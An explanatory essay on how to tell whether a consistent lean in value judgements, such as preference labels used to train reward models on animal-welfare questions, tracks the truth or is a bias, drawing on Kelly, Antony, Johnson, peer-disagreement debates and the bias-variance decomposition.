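# When a systematic lean in value judgements tracks the truth and when it is a bias

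## What counts as a lean, a bias and a truth-conducive judgement?

A lean is a consistent tilt of judgements in one direction relative to a stated baseline, whether or not the tilt is an error. People who judge what is better or worse often lean, and so do AI systems that learn from their judgements. People usually call such a tilt a "bias", which in everyday English implies a mistake. But accurate judges will also lean when the truth itself lies to one side of the baseline.

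Suppose a company that builds a chat assistant pays labellers to choose the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs about the treatment of farm animals. In one pair, the user has asked whether eggs from uncaged hens are worth the extra money. One answer covers price and nutrition and mentions the hens in passing, while the other is mostly about what confinement does to them. In every pair, one answer gives more weight to animal suffering, and the labellers choose that answer in 700 pairs.

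Whether 700 is too many depends on how often the higher-weight answer really is the better one. If it is better in 700 pairs, the lean is the right size. If it is better in 500, the labellers chose it 200 times too many, and if it is better in 850, they chose it 150 times too few. The labels are identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the size of a lean alone whether it is an error. They also need to know something about the target, which is whatever the judgements ought to get right. An answer key, meaning an independent record of the correct judgements, would be best, but nobody has one for questions about farm animals.

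Even a lean of the right size does not guarantee the right labels, because the labellers may choose the higher-weight answer 700 times and choose it in the wrong pairs. Counting the possible overlaps gives the limits:

| Pairs in which the higher-weight answer is truly better | The labellers' 700 | Fewest possible wrong labels | Most possible wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 too high | 200 | 800 |
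| 700 | exactly right | 0 | 600 |
| 850 | 150 too low | 150 | 450 |

The cause of a lean matters too. If the labellers like long answers, and the higher-weight answer happens to be the longer one in 700 pairs, the total could match the truth by luck. A new batch with different lengths would break the match. A lean is tracking when it exists because the target is lopsided in that direction, and it is a distortion when it comes from something unrelated to the target and pulls judgements away from the target.

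A way of judging is truth-conducive when it tends to produce more accurate judgements than the available alternatives in a given environment. The same rule can therefore be truth-conducive in one environment and not in another. With 1,000 labels, the crude rule "always pick the higher-weight answer" gets 850 right if the true count is 850, while tossing a coin would get about 500. If the true count is 500, the rule does no better than the coin.

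### Leaning relative to what?

The labellers' 700 is a lean of 200 relative to an even split. It is no lean relative to another panel that also chose 700, and it is a lean in the other direction relative to a panel of animal-welfare scientists who chose 900. None of these baselines is necessarily correct.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) cites employment figures in which women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either deviation is morally objectionable depends on what the share ought to be and why it differs, which the employment figures cannot settle. The paper also discusses a self-driving car that learned only from traffic in Pittsburgh. The car may fit Pittsburgh's driving customs perfectly and still be biased for use across the United States.

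The two answers in a pairwise comparison differ in how much weight they give to suffering, and that difference may well bear on which is better, so they are not like cases. An even split of 500 is still a tempting baseline because it seems to assume nothing. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) reports the philosopher Thomas Kelly's explanation of this temptation: good and bad biases both appear to break the rule that like cases deserve like treatment.

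Requiring an even split assumes that the higher-weight answer is better exactly half the time. In a parallel case from decision theory, Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, describe an "unbiased" decision-maker who always picks whichever of two hypotheses makes the evidence more likely. That policy yields the most correct decisions only when both hypotheses are equally probable to begin with. Likewise, if the company told its labellers to bring their choices to 500 each way, and the higher-weight answer were actually better in 850 cases, at least 350 labels would be wrong.

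Sometimes there is good reason to expect an even split. If the company shuffles the order of the two answers at random, the better answer will come first in about half the pairs, so labellers who choose the first answer 700 times in 1,000 are making at least 200 or so mistakes. We know the right proportion here because of the shuffling, but no such procedure fixes how often the higher-weight answer is better. That depends partly on how the company picked its pairs. If most of the higher-weight answers are badly written or get the facts wrong, the number that are better will be low however much animal suffering matters.

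### Four senses of "bias"

Statisticians have the most exact definition. An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into an estimate, and its statistical bias is the gap between its average output and the true value:

$$\text{bias} = \text{average estimate} - \text{true value}$$

If 20% of a population will catch a disease, a researcher who reports the sick share of each sample of ten people will average 20% over many samples, so that rule has no bias. Hahn and Harris compare it with a Bayesian rule that treats every possible share as equally likely before the data come in. In effect, this adds one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy person to each sample. The Bayesian rule's average estimate is 25%, a bias of five percentage points, but its estimates are typically nearer the truth because they vary less from sample to sample.

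*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes systematic distortion from random error, which distorts on one occasion but balances out on average. If the true count in the farm-animal example were 500, panels that chose 480, 530 and 490 would show random error, while panels that kept choosing numbers near 700 would be biased.

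Machine-learning researchers also speak of inductive bias, the set of assumptions that lets a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. No learner can do without it. Johnson illustrates the idea with human vision. The light reaching the eye from a shaded disc on a page fits a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below or a flat patch of ink. People see a bump, because human vision works on the assumption that light comes from above. That assumption is nearly always right outdoors but misleads on the printed page, where the patch is flat. A deep-sea animal that lived with light from below would do better with the opposite assumption.

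Psychologists mostly use "bias" to mean cognitive bias, a systematic departure from a norm of good reasoning. If someone gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance and rain with strong wind a 40% chance, we can tell without any weather records that they have broken a rule of probability, because rain with strong wind cannot be more likely than rain.

Fairness bias is a systematic and unjustified disadvantage to a person or group. One of Johnson's examples is an admissions program for graduate study in mathematics that scores applicants by their similarity to people who succeeded in the past. Most of those people were men, and the program rejects a woman named Mary. NIST holds that the statistical sense of bias does not cover all the risks from biased AI, and its guide also covers systemic and human bias.

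A single lean can be a bias in one of these senses and not in another. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that will help to allocate health care. Because its predictions will shape the future population and its designers think the present distribution of care is unjust, they train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the existing one. This makes the algorithm statistically biased relative to today's population, but that is how its designers make it unbiased by their moral standard. An algorithm can also be accurate but legally biased, if its accuracy depends on information the law forbids it to use. Whether an accurate lean can be unfair is therefore a real question, as is whether every bias departs from how one ought to judge, which philosophers dispute.

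Danks and London themselves use "bias" in an old, neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard, and they sort algorithmic bias by where it enters. Each of their five entry points has a counterpart in the farm-animal example:

- Training data: all the labellers might live in one city.
- Focus: the system might use information it ought to ignore, or ignore information that would help, such as a labeller's expertise.
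- Processing: engineers might choose a learning method that smooths out odd labels, which biases the result statistically and often makes it more reliable.
- Transfer: someone might take a system built on shoppers' preferences and use it to advise a regulator.
- Interpretation: a user might read a prediction of what labellers will choose as a measurement of what is right.

They conclude that an accusation of bias is uninformative until the accuser states the standard, how far the judgement deviates from it and why that matters. That seems right, and it applies equally to claims of neutrality.

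### Preference labels and reward models

Each of the 1,000 choices is a preference label, a record that a judge preferred one of two answers. The judge need not be human. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic checkers as further sources of labels. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that labellers often grade how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly keep only the choice itself.

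Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the chat assistant. Lambert describes this as one part of present-day training. Another part rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check against an answer key, as in mathematics. Developers have no answer key for questions about the treatment of hens, so they rely on labels.

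The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70% and a gap of 1.73 gives 85%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If a reward model could detect only which answer gives suffering more weight, training on the labellers' 700 choices would produce a gap of 0.85, whether the true count was 500, 700 or 850. Real reward models process the whole text, but they too are trained on the judges' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the model approximates human preferences and that the true reward is unobserved.

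Training the assistant can also amplify the lean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealised formula in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e raised to β times its score, then rescales. A higher β makes the scores affect the probabilities more strongly. If the assistant is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and their scores differ by 0.85, it then gives the higher-scoring answer 70% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% at β = 5.

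A reward model's lean can come from sources other than its labels. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama language models and some on Google's Gemma, using 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variants of "Love", so something besides the labels affected the scores. This comparison measures each family's lean against the other family. Nobody has a correct ranking of love and freedom to check them against, so the result cannot show which family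 is in error, but if a single ranking is correct, at least one family has it wrong.

Many newer reward models write out reasons before they judge, or work through a list of criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) attributes this shift partly to the opacity of single scores. One widely used prompt for such AI judges, which Lambert reproduces, tells the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers. The instruction about order is easy to write because everyone agrees that order has nothing to do with quality, whereas people don't agree on how much weight to give animal suffering.

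### What "true" could mean for a value judgement

So far this report has used "truly better" for whatever makes a label correct. The phrase could mean at least three things, and which of the 700 labels are correct may depend on which meaning is used.

Truth here could mean a fact independent of anyone's attitudes. On this reading, how bad it is to confine hens doesn't depend on what labellers, companies or whole societies think, and a unanimous panel could be wrong about every pair it compares. This is the most literal sense of tracking the truth, but also the hardest to apply, because no instrument measures such facts and agreement among judges is weak evidence of them. Psychologists met a milder version of this difficulty when they studied how well people judge one another's character. Early researchers had no independent measure of traits such as friendliness, so they counted agreement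 within a group as accuracy. Hahn and Harris recount how methodological critiques in the 1950s showed that such data were very hard to interpret and more or less ended that line of work.

Alternatively, the better answer could be the one that judges would accept if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully. Actual labellers could then be wrong, since they are short of time and may know little about how hens live. We could investigate this by giving some labellers good evidence and an afternoon to consider it, then checking whether the figure of 700 changes. A lean that vanished under those conditions would look like a distortion. But no real labeller is fully informed, and two careful judges might still disagree.

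On the most modest reading, "better" means better according to the considered preferences of a named population, such as the adults of one country. Much technical work on reward models already aims at roughly this. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) begins by fixing a set of users and describes the standard method as producing a language model that reflects that population's preferences. On this reading, a good survey could come close to establishing which judgements are correct. The preferences must be considered ones, because otherwise every sincere snap choice would be correct by definition and the only possible error would be asking the wrong people. Someone must also choose the population. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that when groups disagree, ordinary reward learning can act as a hidden rule for weighing their preferences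 against one another, with no theory of whose preferences count.

The same labels can be biased in opposite directions under these readings. Suppose a country's considered preferences favour the higher-weight answer in 500 pairs, while the independent moral facts, if there are any, favour it in 850. The labellers' 700 is then too high as a report of public opinion and too low as a report of the moral facts.

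Some philosophers deny that value judgements can be true. Non-cognitivists hold that "this answer is better" expresses an attitude, much as applause does. Error theorists hold that people who say it are trying to state a fact, but that there are no such facts. On either view, there is no independent moral truth for the labellers' lean to track. Some non-cognitivists still call value judgements true, but only as a way of endorsing them, and they can still criticise the lean from within their own values.

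Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still pursue much of this inquiry. What a population prefers on reflection is an empirical matter, so the denier can say that 700 is an inaccurate figure for it. Many labels also rest on factual beliefs, for instance about whether fish feel pain or how much room a caged hen has, and those beliefs are true or false on anyone's view. A labeller who reverses her verdict when the two answers swap places has made some kind of mistake, whether or not moral facts exist. The denier will find it harder to treat the charge of fairness bias as a statement of fact, because the definition of fairness bias includes the word "unjustified", and calling something unjustified is a value judgement.

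## Is bias always a departure from how one ought to judge?

The two main philosophical theories of bias answer this question differently. Thomas Kelly holds that bias in the objectionable sense is always a departure from how one ought to judge. Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson hold that a bias is whatever settles a question the evidence leaves open, and that it may be good or bad. On Kelly's theory, anyone who objects to the farm-animal labellers as biased is accusing them of a mistake, whereas on Antony and Johnson's the labellers could admit to a bias without having done anything wrong.

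### The norm-theoretic and functional accounts

In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) defends what he calls the norm-theoretic account, on which objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. A norm in this sense is a rule that really binds us, not just a custom. Plausible examples are that we should fit our beliefs to our evidence and that we should treat people with respect. In Johnson's admissions example, Mary applies for graduate study in mathematics with excellent grades. An evaluator who ignores her grades breaks the norm about evidence, and one who won't consider her because he doesn't respect women breaks the norm about respect. The word "systematic" excludes random slips, so an evaluator who occasionally misreads a transcript is careless but not biased.

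By this definition, the 700 labels are biased only if the labellers broke a genuine norm. "Choose each kind of answer equally often" isn't a genuine norm, so the labels aren't biased merely because 700 is more than 500.

Antony and Johnson start from the fact that any finite body of evidence fits many different conclusions, which philosophers call underdetermination. Something besides the evidence has to pick one, and on their functional account, whatever does so is a bias. Johnson's slogan is that "bias exists anywhere induction does", where induction means inference that goes beyond the evidence. The idea is close to inductive bias in machine learning, and she names the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's work of the 1980s as perhaps its nearest precedent.

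Her main example is the shaded disc that people see as a bump. The evidence is the pattern of light on the retina, and the bias is the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 such discs, of which 950 are real bumps lit from above and 50 are flat prints. With the assumption, the viewer is right 950 times. Without any assumption, she would have to guess, and choosing at random between a bump, a dent and a flat surface would make her right about 333 times. With the opposite assumption, she would see 1,000 dents and be wrong every time.

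Vision scientists had to discover this assumption by experiment because nobody finds it by introspection, and Johnson concludes that people are often unaware of their own biases. She also concludes that a bias need not be a belief. In her admissions example, three evaluators reject Mary: a man who has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought, a professed egalitarian to whom Mary just seems less suitable, and a computer program trained on past students. All three get from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", so they have the same bias on the functional account, although only the first would state it.

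On the functional account, the viewer's bias operates in all 1,000 patches, but on Kelly's account she departs from no norm when she sees the 950 real bumps correctly, so nothing is objectionable in those cases. Kelly still has to explain why vision scientists speak of a "bias" at all. He again appeals to the rule about treating like cases alike, which the viewer seems to break by favouring one of several readings that fit the light equally well. He denies that the rule always holds, because a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay would starve if it obeyed.

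Johnson thinks that the two accounts agree here, because the identical bales are one more case in which the evidence leaves the choice open. Kelly disagrees. He replied to her in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), part of a *Philosophical Studies* symposium on his book, arguing that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as underdetermination. Mary's grades illustrate why somemight think so. An evaluator who has seen them and still rejects her as bad at mathematics is overriding the evidence rather than filling a gap in it. Johnson could correctly answer that even perfect grades never guarantee success, so a gap always remains. But by that standard, the evidence leaves nearly every question open.

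The functional account fits the farm-animal labels better than it fits Mary's grades. A labeller can't learn how much a hen's suffering matters from two answers about the price of eggs. She has to rely on her own assumptions about that, and so does a labeller on a panel that splits 500–500. Both panels are therefore biased in the functional sense, and neither can claim to have judged on the evidence alone. The account doesn't yet give a reason to prefer one panel's assumptions to the other's.

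### Antony's bias paradox

Antony identified this gap in 1993 and returns to it in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022). When women entered universities in larger numbers in the 1980s, feminist scholars showed how male dominance had distorted work in history, economics and biology. Some also attacked the ideal of objectivity itself. They argued that all human knowledge comes from some particular position, so nobody can achieve a view from nowhere, and the men who thought they had were mistaken. Antony noticed that the two criticisms undercut each other, because if nobody can be impartial, it is unclear what is wrong with the partiality of men. She calls this the bias paradox. *The bias paradox*, a later discussion, describes the dilemma as a seeming choice between pure impartiality and a relativism in which anything goes, and adds that everyone who gives up on pure neutrality faces it,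 feminist or not.

Antony argues that bad biases are ordinary biases working in the wrong circumstances, and that we could not do without biases. Children master the grammar of their language by about the age of four, without formal instruction and from speech that fits countless other grammars, so they must start with strong expectations about what a grammar can be like. Scientists prefer simple theories to complicated ones, though they cannot prove in advance that nature is simple. Such preferences are worth keeping because they lead to successful predictions.

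Antony thinks prejudice comes from equally ordinary habits of thought. Psychologists have found that children and adults treat many categories as if their members shared a hidden inner nature. People accept the sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease" though only a tiny fraction do, and the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains this by our readiness to attribute a striking and dangerous property to a whole kind. That readiness is sensible when dealing with ticks. When people apply the same habit to a religious or ethnic group that seems alien to them, a few violent individuals can damage the reputation of millions. Because the habit is the same in both cases, Antony concludes that the fault lies in a social environment shaped by injustice.

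This answer works well for the shaded disc, where an assumption that succeeds outdoors fails on the page. It works less well for prejudice. Antony reports that adults don't generalise in this way about groups to which they belong. That asymmetry is part of the habit, and it would presumably survive in a just society, where some groups would still be unfamiliar to others and some of their members would still commit memorable crimes. She could reply that fewer groups would seem alien in such a society, but the habit would still produce false beliefs about those that did.

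Antony excuses some biases, but not a bias towards what one wants to be true. She argues that there is no reason to think such a bias useful, because nothing in the world corrects it. For this reason, she thinks tobacco companies should not fund research on smoking, and she objects that Ohio's secretary of state in 2004, who was in charge of election policy, was also honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign in the state. She still wants inquiry to be objective, by which she means that the inquirers as a group should have no common stake in the result. A panel on farm animals made up entirely of egg producers, or entirely of people who raise money for animal charities, would fail that test.

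Antony's exception concerns wishful thinking and conflicts of interest, not love. She thinks that parents should favour their own children, provided that society gives every child someone who can do the same. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a similar case, in which a woman at a swimming pool reasons impartially about whom to save and fails a child to whom she has a special obligation. Most of us would find her callous. If she were the lifeguard, with equal duties to every swimmer, the same choice would be tragic but not callous. So morality can require a parent to favour a particular child, even though the same lean would be a failing in a lifeguard. To decide whether labellers ought to favour their own country, species or customers, we have to know whether their role is more like the parent's or the lifeguard's.

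Circumstances are "wrong" when the resulting judgements are false or unjust, and both are failures to judge as one should. Antony's theory therefore needs norms like Kelly's to separate good biases from bad ones. Johnson makes much the same point when she treats the two accounts as complementary.

A lean in value judgements is also harder to check. Successful predictions can support the preference for simple theories, and running a finger over the page will show that the disc is flat. But a lean towards giving more weight to a hen's suffering makes no prediction that could fail in this way. The labellers' experience of labelling would be the same whether their assumptions were exactly right for their circumstances or exactly wrong.

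### Objections to Kelly's account

Most of Kelly's critics complain that his definition covers too much. Johnson points out that she could mispronounce the name "Gödel" as "girdle" every time without being biased. Kelly himself discusses mispronunciation, as well as a person who makes the same mistake in every long division. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of people who regularly commit a fallacy, such as reasoning that since rain makes the street wet, and the street is wet, it must have rained. All of these are systematic departures from a standard of correctness, but hardly anyone would call them biases.

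Kelly accepts that the examples count against his view. He replies that he is offering an explication, a term he borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An explication replaces an imprecise everyday concept with a more precise one that captures what is theoretically important, and it may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer answers that counting every logical blunder as a bias is much more than a marginal difference.

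The review also describes a basketball referee. When a defender steps sideways into the path of the player with the ball, the rules make it a foul by the defender, but this referee always calls it against the player with the ball. He does so equally often for both teams. The reviewer thinks that he is incompetent but not biased, whereas on Kelly's account he must be biased, because his errors follow a pattern. (The incompetent referee in Kelly's own example errs at random, so the problem doesn't arise.) But whether this referee leans depends on the baseline. He favours neither team, but he heavily favours defenders over attackers, and a team that relied on driving at the basket would have good reason to complain of bias.

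The mispronouncer is a harder case for Kelly, because mispronouncing words doesn't favour one side over another. Perhaps the everyday word "bias" applies only when there are sides to favour as well as a pattern of error. If so, Kelly's definition is too broad, but this doesn't matter for preference labels, which always choose one answer over another.

A third objection concerns people who reason well from misleading evidence. People once believed that the sun went round the earth because they saw it cross the sky. They were wrong, but the reviewer finds it obvious that they weren't biased, since they believed what their evidence supported. The reviewer suggests that Kelly stop treating truth as a norm that binds believers and keep only the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence. We would then still aim at truth, but we wouldn't be at fault just for missing it.

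In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly instead accepts that rationality can sometimes require a person to be biased, even in the pejorative sense, so that she could escape the bias only by becoming irrational. He also holds that someone can be biased because of her social environment even when her own thinking is faultless. He calls this view externalism about bias and gives it a full defence in *Political Epistemology, Rationality, and Externalism about Bias* (2025).

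Suppose a labeller has, through no fault of her own, read about hens only in the egg industry's brochures, and so thinks that caged birds are content. She keeps choosing the answer that gives less weight to their suffering. According to Kelly, she can be both rational and biased, while the reviewer would call her rational and unlucky. They can still agree about her labels. If caged hens do suffer badly, her lean is a distortion whichever of them is right about her, because it comes from what the brochures' publishers wanted to sell. Deciding whether to correct the labels therefore doesn't require settling the question of blame.

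Hudson quotes the philosophers of science Heather Douglas and Kevin Elliott, who define bias as "a systematic deviation from truth (or from accuracy)". He himself defines a piece of statistical reasoning as biased if factors that make its conclusion less likely to be true have influenced it. On either definition, we can call the labeller with the brochures biased without deciding whether she reasoned badly.

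### Is there a neutral sense of "bias"?

Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. A bent coin, for example, departs from the standard that fair coins set, and we call it biased without criticising it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, attacks this distinction. Kelly uses it first to protect his definition from counterexamples and later to answer the sceptic who doubts that there is an external world. In that answer, he concedes that we are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses but maintains that we know they are false. Berker argues that the distinction fails in both uses, and he doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense at all.

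In his December 2025 reply in the same symposium, Kelly resists the suggestion that all non-evaluative uses of the word "bias" are misuses. He also says what kind of thing he thinks a non-pejorative bias is, and defends the possibility of knowing something through a bias.

The history of the word gives Kelly some support. According to an excerpt from his book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the uses of "bias" that matter here come from lawn bowling, where makers weighted one side of each ball so that it would roll in a curve. This deliberate bias gave the game much of its interest. But the excerpt also describes the bias as distorting the ball's natural path, and a word's sixteenth-century meaning doesn't determine its meaning now. Bent coins seem to be better evidence, since people still call them biased without meaning it as a criticism.

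If Berker is right, though, Antony and Johnson are using "bias" in a sense the word doesn't have, and a company that reports "a bias towards animal welfare" in its labels is accusing its labellers of departing from how they ought to judge. The company can avoid the dispute by reporting how far the labels lean towards animal welfare.

### Charges of bias depend on views about the topic

Whichever definition we adopt, we usually can't tell who is biased without taking a view on the subject in dispute. Kelly calls this the perspectival character of bias attributions. From the same labels, someone who thinks the higher-weight answer is better in 850 of the 1,000 pairs will conclude that the labellers are biased against animals, while someone who thinks it is better in 500 will conclude that they are biased in favour of animals. Both are applying Kelly's definition correctly, given their own view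 of which answers are better.

In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly asks when we are committed to thinking that people who disagree with us are biased as well as mistaken. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the true count is 500 and the labellers have an independent 20% chance of getting each pair wrong, in either direction. The errors would roughly cancel, and the labellers would choose the higher-weight answer about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 13. A count of 700 would be nearly sixteen standard deviations away, which would practically never happen by chance. So someone who is confident of 500 can't attribute the 700 to random error. She has to suppose that something pushed the labellers in one direction, and if accuracy is a genuine norm, that makes them biased on Kelly's account.

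Kelly uses the same idea to explain two familiar facts. People accused of bias often reply that the accuser only thinks so because he is biased himself. The norm-theoretic account makes this reply intelligible, because the accuser must be relying on some view of what is correct. People also tend to see themselves as less biased than their peers, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Someone who checks her own judgements normally does so against norms she already accepts, so she will usually find that they comply. Kelly thinks introspection could not be a reliable test for bias even in principle.

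A charge of bias also gives us a reason to stop listening. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, recalls that the philosopher Hilary Putnam decided a certain "complex of emotions and judgments" was keeping his libertarian colleague Robert Nozick from perceiving political matters properly. Putnam kept his own political views at least partly because he regarded Nozick as biased, though Nozick could have said the same about him.

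### Should a charge of bias rest on independent grounds?

The philosopher David Christensen has proposed a principle, Independence, that limits how far we may use our own values in this way to decide whose values are biased. It requires us to set aside our own reasoning about a disputed claim when we assess how much weight to give someone's opinion on it. Kelly, in *Online Papers*, reports Christensen's view that this principle separates philosophers who think disagreement should make us much less confident from those who don't.

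In the standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Nearly everyone agrees that the first friend should become much less sure of her answer. It would be cheating for her to argue that, since the share is $43 and her friend said $45, her friend must have made a mistake.

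Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows what would go wrong if that argument were allowed. He calls someone your epistemic peer if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken. Imagine that you and a peer judge the same races and disagree about 100 of them. If you could favour your own verdict each time, you would end up with what looked like good evidence that you are the better judge, without ever learning the results. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should give a peer's verdict the same weight as your own, which he calls the equal weight view.

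That seems to imply that we should suspend judgement about almost everything controversial. Elga thinks it doesn't, and uses abortion as his example (quoted in McGlynn 2007, *Elga on Disagreement*). Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights figure prominently in the correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on this question, and the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to revise her view.

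Ann has technically followed Independence, but she has still used her own values to discount Beth's. Beth can discount Ann's the same way, so the procedure will confirm whatever outlook a person starts with. A stricter version of the principle would have Ann set aside her views on souls, infants and rights as well. But those views were most of her evidence about Beth's moral competence, and without them she might have no grounds for thinking Beth either more or less competent than herself. It also isn't obvious where to draw the line between the disputed question and related ones. In the farm-animal case, a critic of the labellers who sets aside her opinions about hens but keeps her opinions about pigs and fish has set aside very little.

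McGlynn raises a different problem for anyone who must decide between other people's judgements. He imagines two philosophers, both more expert than he is, who hold opposite theories of vagueness. Each may be able to dismiss the other because of their background disagreements. McGlynn can't borrow those reasons, and it would be presumptuous of him to rely on his own, so it seems he must suspend judgement after all. A company whose two panels of animal-welfare experts disagree is in a similar position, except that it still has to decide what to train its reward model on.

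Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view, arguing that it ignores the difference between the peer who judged the evidence correctly and the one who misjudged it. He adds that it would let two people make their unreasonable opinions reasonable simply by splitting the difference. In his view, the right response depends on all the evidence, including the evidence about the original question. His book extends this idea to bias. He argues that, other things being equal, a person who is in fact unbiased is generally in a stronger position than a biased person to resist the pressure to doubt herself. She may even rely on being unbiased to conclude that her opponent is the biased one. That begs the question against the opponent, but Kelly thinks that some question-begging reasoning is permissible.

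Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, finds problems with each of Kelly's reasons for this. He also objects that Kelly neglects the new evil demon intuition. If a demon fed someone experiences exactly like yours, all of them false, that person would seem just as justified as you are, even though only you would be right. Likewise, a biased person might be as justified as an unbiased one if everything looks the same to both. Kelly replies in *Bias Defended* (2024) that the unbiased believer is generally in the stronger position.

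The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar worry with an example. A man called Truenorth has inherited a reliable inner compass but has no evidence that he has one. At a party, his friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. They do this ten times without telling him how he did, and he is right every time. The reviewer grants that Truenorth is reliable but thinks he is no more rational than someone who guesses and gets lucky.

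The story depends on Truenorth getting no feedback. If his friends had told him the results, he would have had excellent evidence of his gift by the tenth attempt. People who judge how much a hen's suffering matters never learn whether they were right, so if some of them have a reliable moral compass, they are in Truenorth's position. Even if Kelly is right that they are better placed than their biased opponents, that doesn't help a third party, because the opponents can make the same claim with equal sincerity. Kelly acknowledges the difficulty, pointing out that people who know about the bias blind spot have a reason to distrust their own impression of being unbiased. He concludes, on what he calls a "perhaps depressing note", that people with accurate views on a topic will tend to choose good sources and become more accurate, while people with biased views will tend to trust the wrong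 sources and become less accurate.

One may use one's own values to judge someone else's, but the verdict is no more secure than the values behind it and can't be used to support them. A critic who is convinced that the true count is 500 may infer that the labellers are biased, but she can't then cite their bias as a further reason to believe in 500, because she inferred the bias from that belief. To persuade someone who starts from a different figure, she needs grounds they both accept, such as evidence that egg producers paid the labellers or that the labellers reverse their choices when the answers swap places.

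Even shared grounds have limits. Pasnau (2020), in *Bias and interpersonal skepticism*, argues that we judge other people's competence, and our own, through biases that we don't know how to correct for. His example is an admissions committee ranking its top 20 candidates from a pool of 200. Its members have no reason to doubt that the strongest-looking candidate is better than the weakest-looking one, but a slight bias could easily reverse two neighbours in the ranking. The same is probably true of judgements about who is biased. We can often recognise a grossly partisan judge, but we should be much less confident about which of two careful panels leans a little too far.

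## How can a built-in lean reduce error?

A built-in lean can reduce error by making judgements less sensitive to chance. It also adds error of its own, so it helps only when the error it removes is larger. This is how the biased rule in Hahn and Harris's disease example could do better than the unbiased one.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a gauge measures a quantity whose true value is $\theta$. Call a single reading $m$, and call the gauge's average over many readings $\bar m$. The error of a single reading has two parts:

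$$m - \theta = (m - \bar m) + (\bar m - \theta)$$

The part in the first brackets is how far this reading happened to fall from the gauge's own average. The part in the second is the gauge's statistical bias, which is the same for every reading. Squaring both sides gives

$$(m - \theta)^2 = (m - \bar m)^2 + 2(m - \bar m)(\bar m - \theta) + (\bar m - \theta)^2$$

Now average over many readings. The first term on the right becomes the variance, which is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average. The last term is the square of the bias and stays as it is. The middle term vanishes, because readings fall above and below their own average by amounts that cancel out. That leaves

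$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Statisticians square errors so that misses in opposite directions don't cancel. Squaring also makes large misses count for more, so one miss of 4 units counts as much as four misses of 2.

Suppose an unbiased gauge reads 2 units too high half the time and 2 units too low the other half, so its variance is 4. If the true value is 2, the gauge shows 4 or 0, and halving every reading gives 2 or 0. The halved readings are exactly right half the time and 2 too low otherwise, so their mean squared error is 2, compared with 4 for the raw readings. Halving cuts the variance from 4 to 1 and introduces a bias of −1, whose square adds 1 to the mean squared error.

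If the true value is 6, the gauge shows 8 or 4, and she halves the reading to report 4 or 2. The variance is again 1, but the bias is now −3, so her mean squared error is 10, compared with 4 if she had reported the readings unchanged. For a true value $\theta$, halving gives a mean squared error of $1 + \theta^2/4$, which is below 4 only when $\theta$ is within about 3.46 of zero.

Pulling readings toward a number other than zero can also reduce error. If she had pulled each reading halfway toward 5 instead of zero, her error for a true value of 6 would have been only 1.25.

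The same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose the company in the farm-animal example asks its judges to score, from −10 to 10, how much better the higher-weight answer is. Four judges give a pair about transporting sheep an average score of 7, but the average over many similar pairs is 3. Averages of four judges have a variance of 4 around the score that the whole pool of judges would give. Recording 5, which pulls the score halfway toward 3, reduces expected error if the whole pool's score for the sheep pair lies within 3.46 of 3, so between about −0.5 and 6.5.

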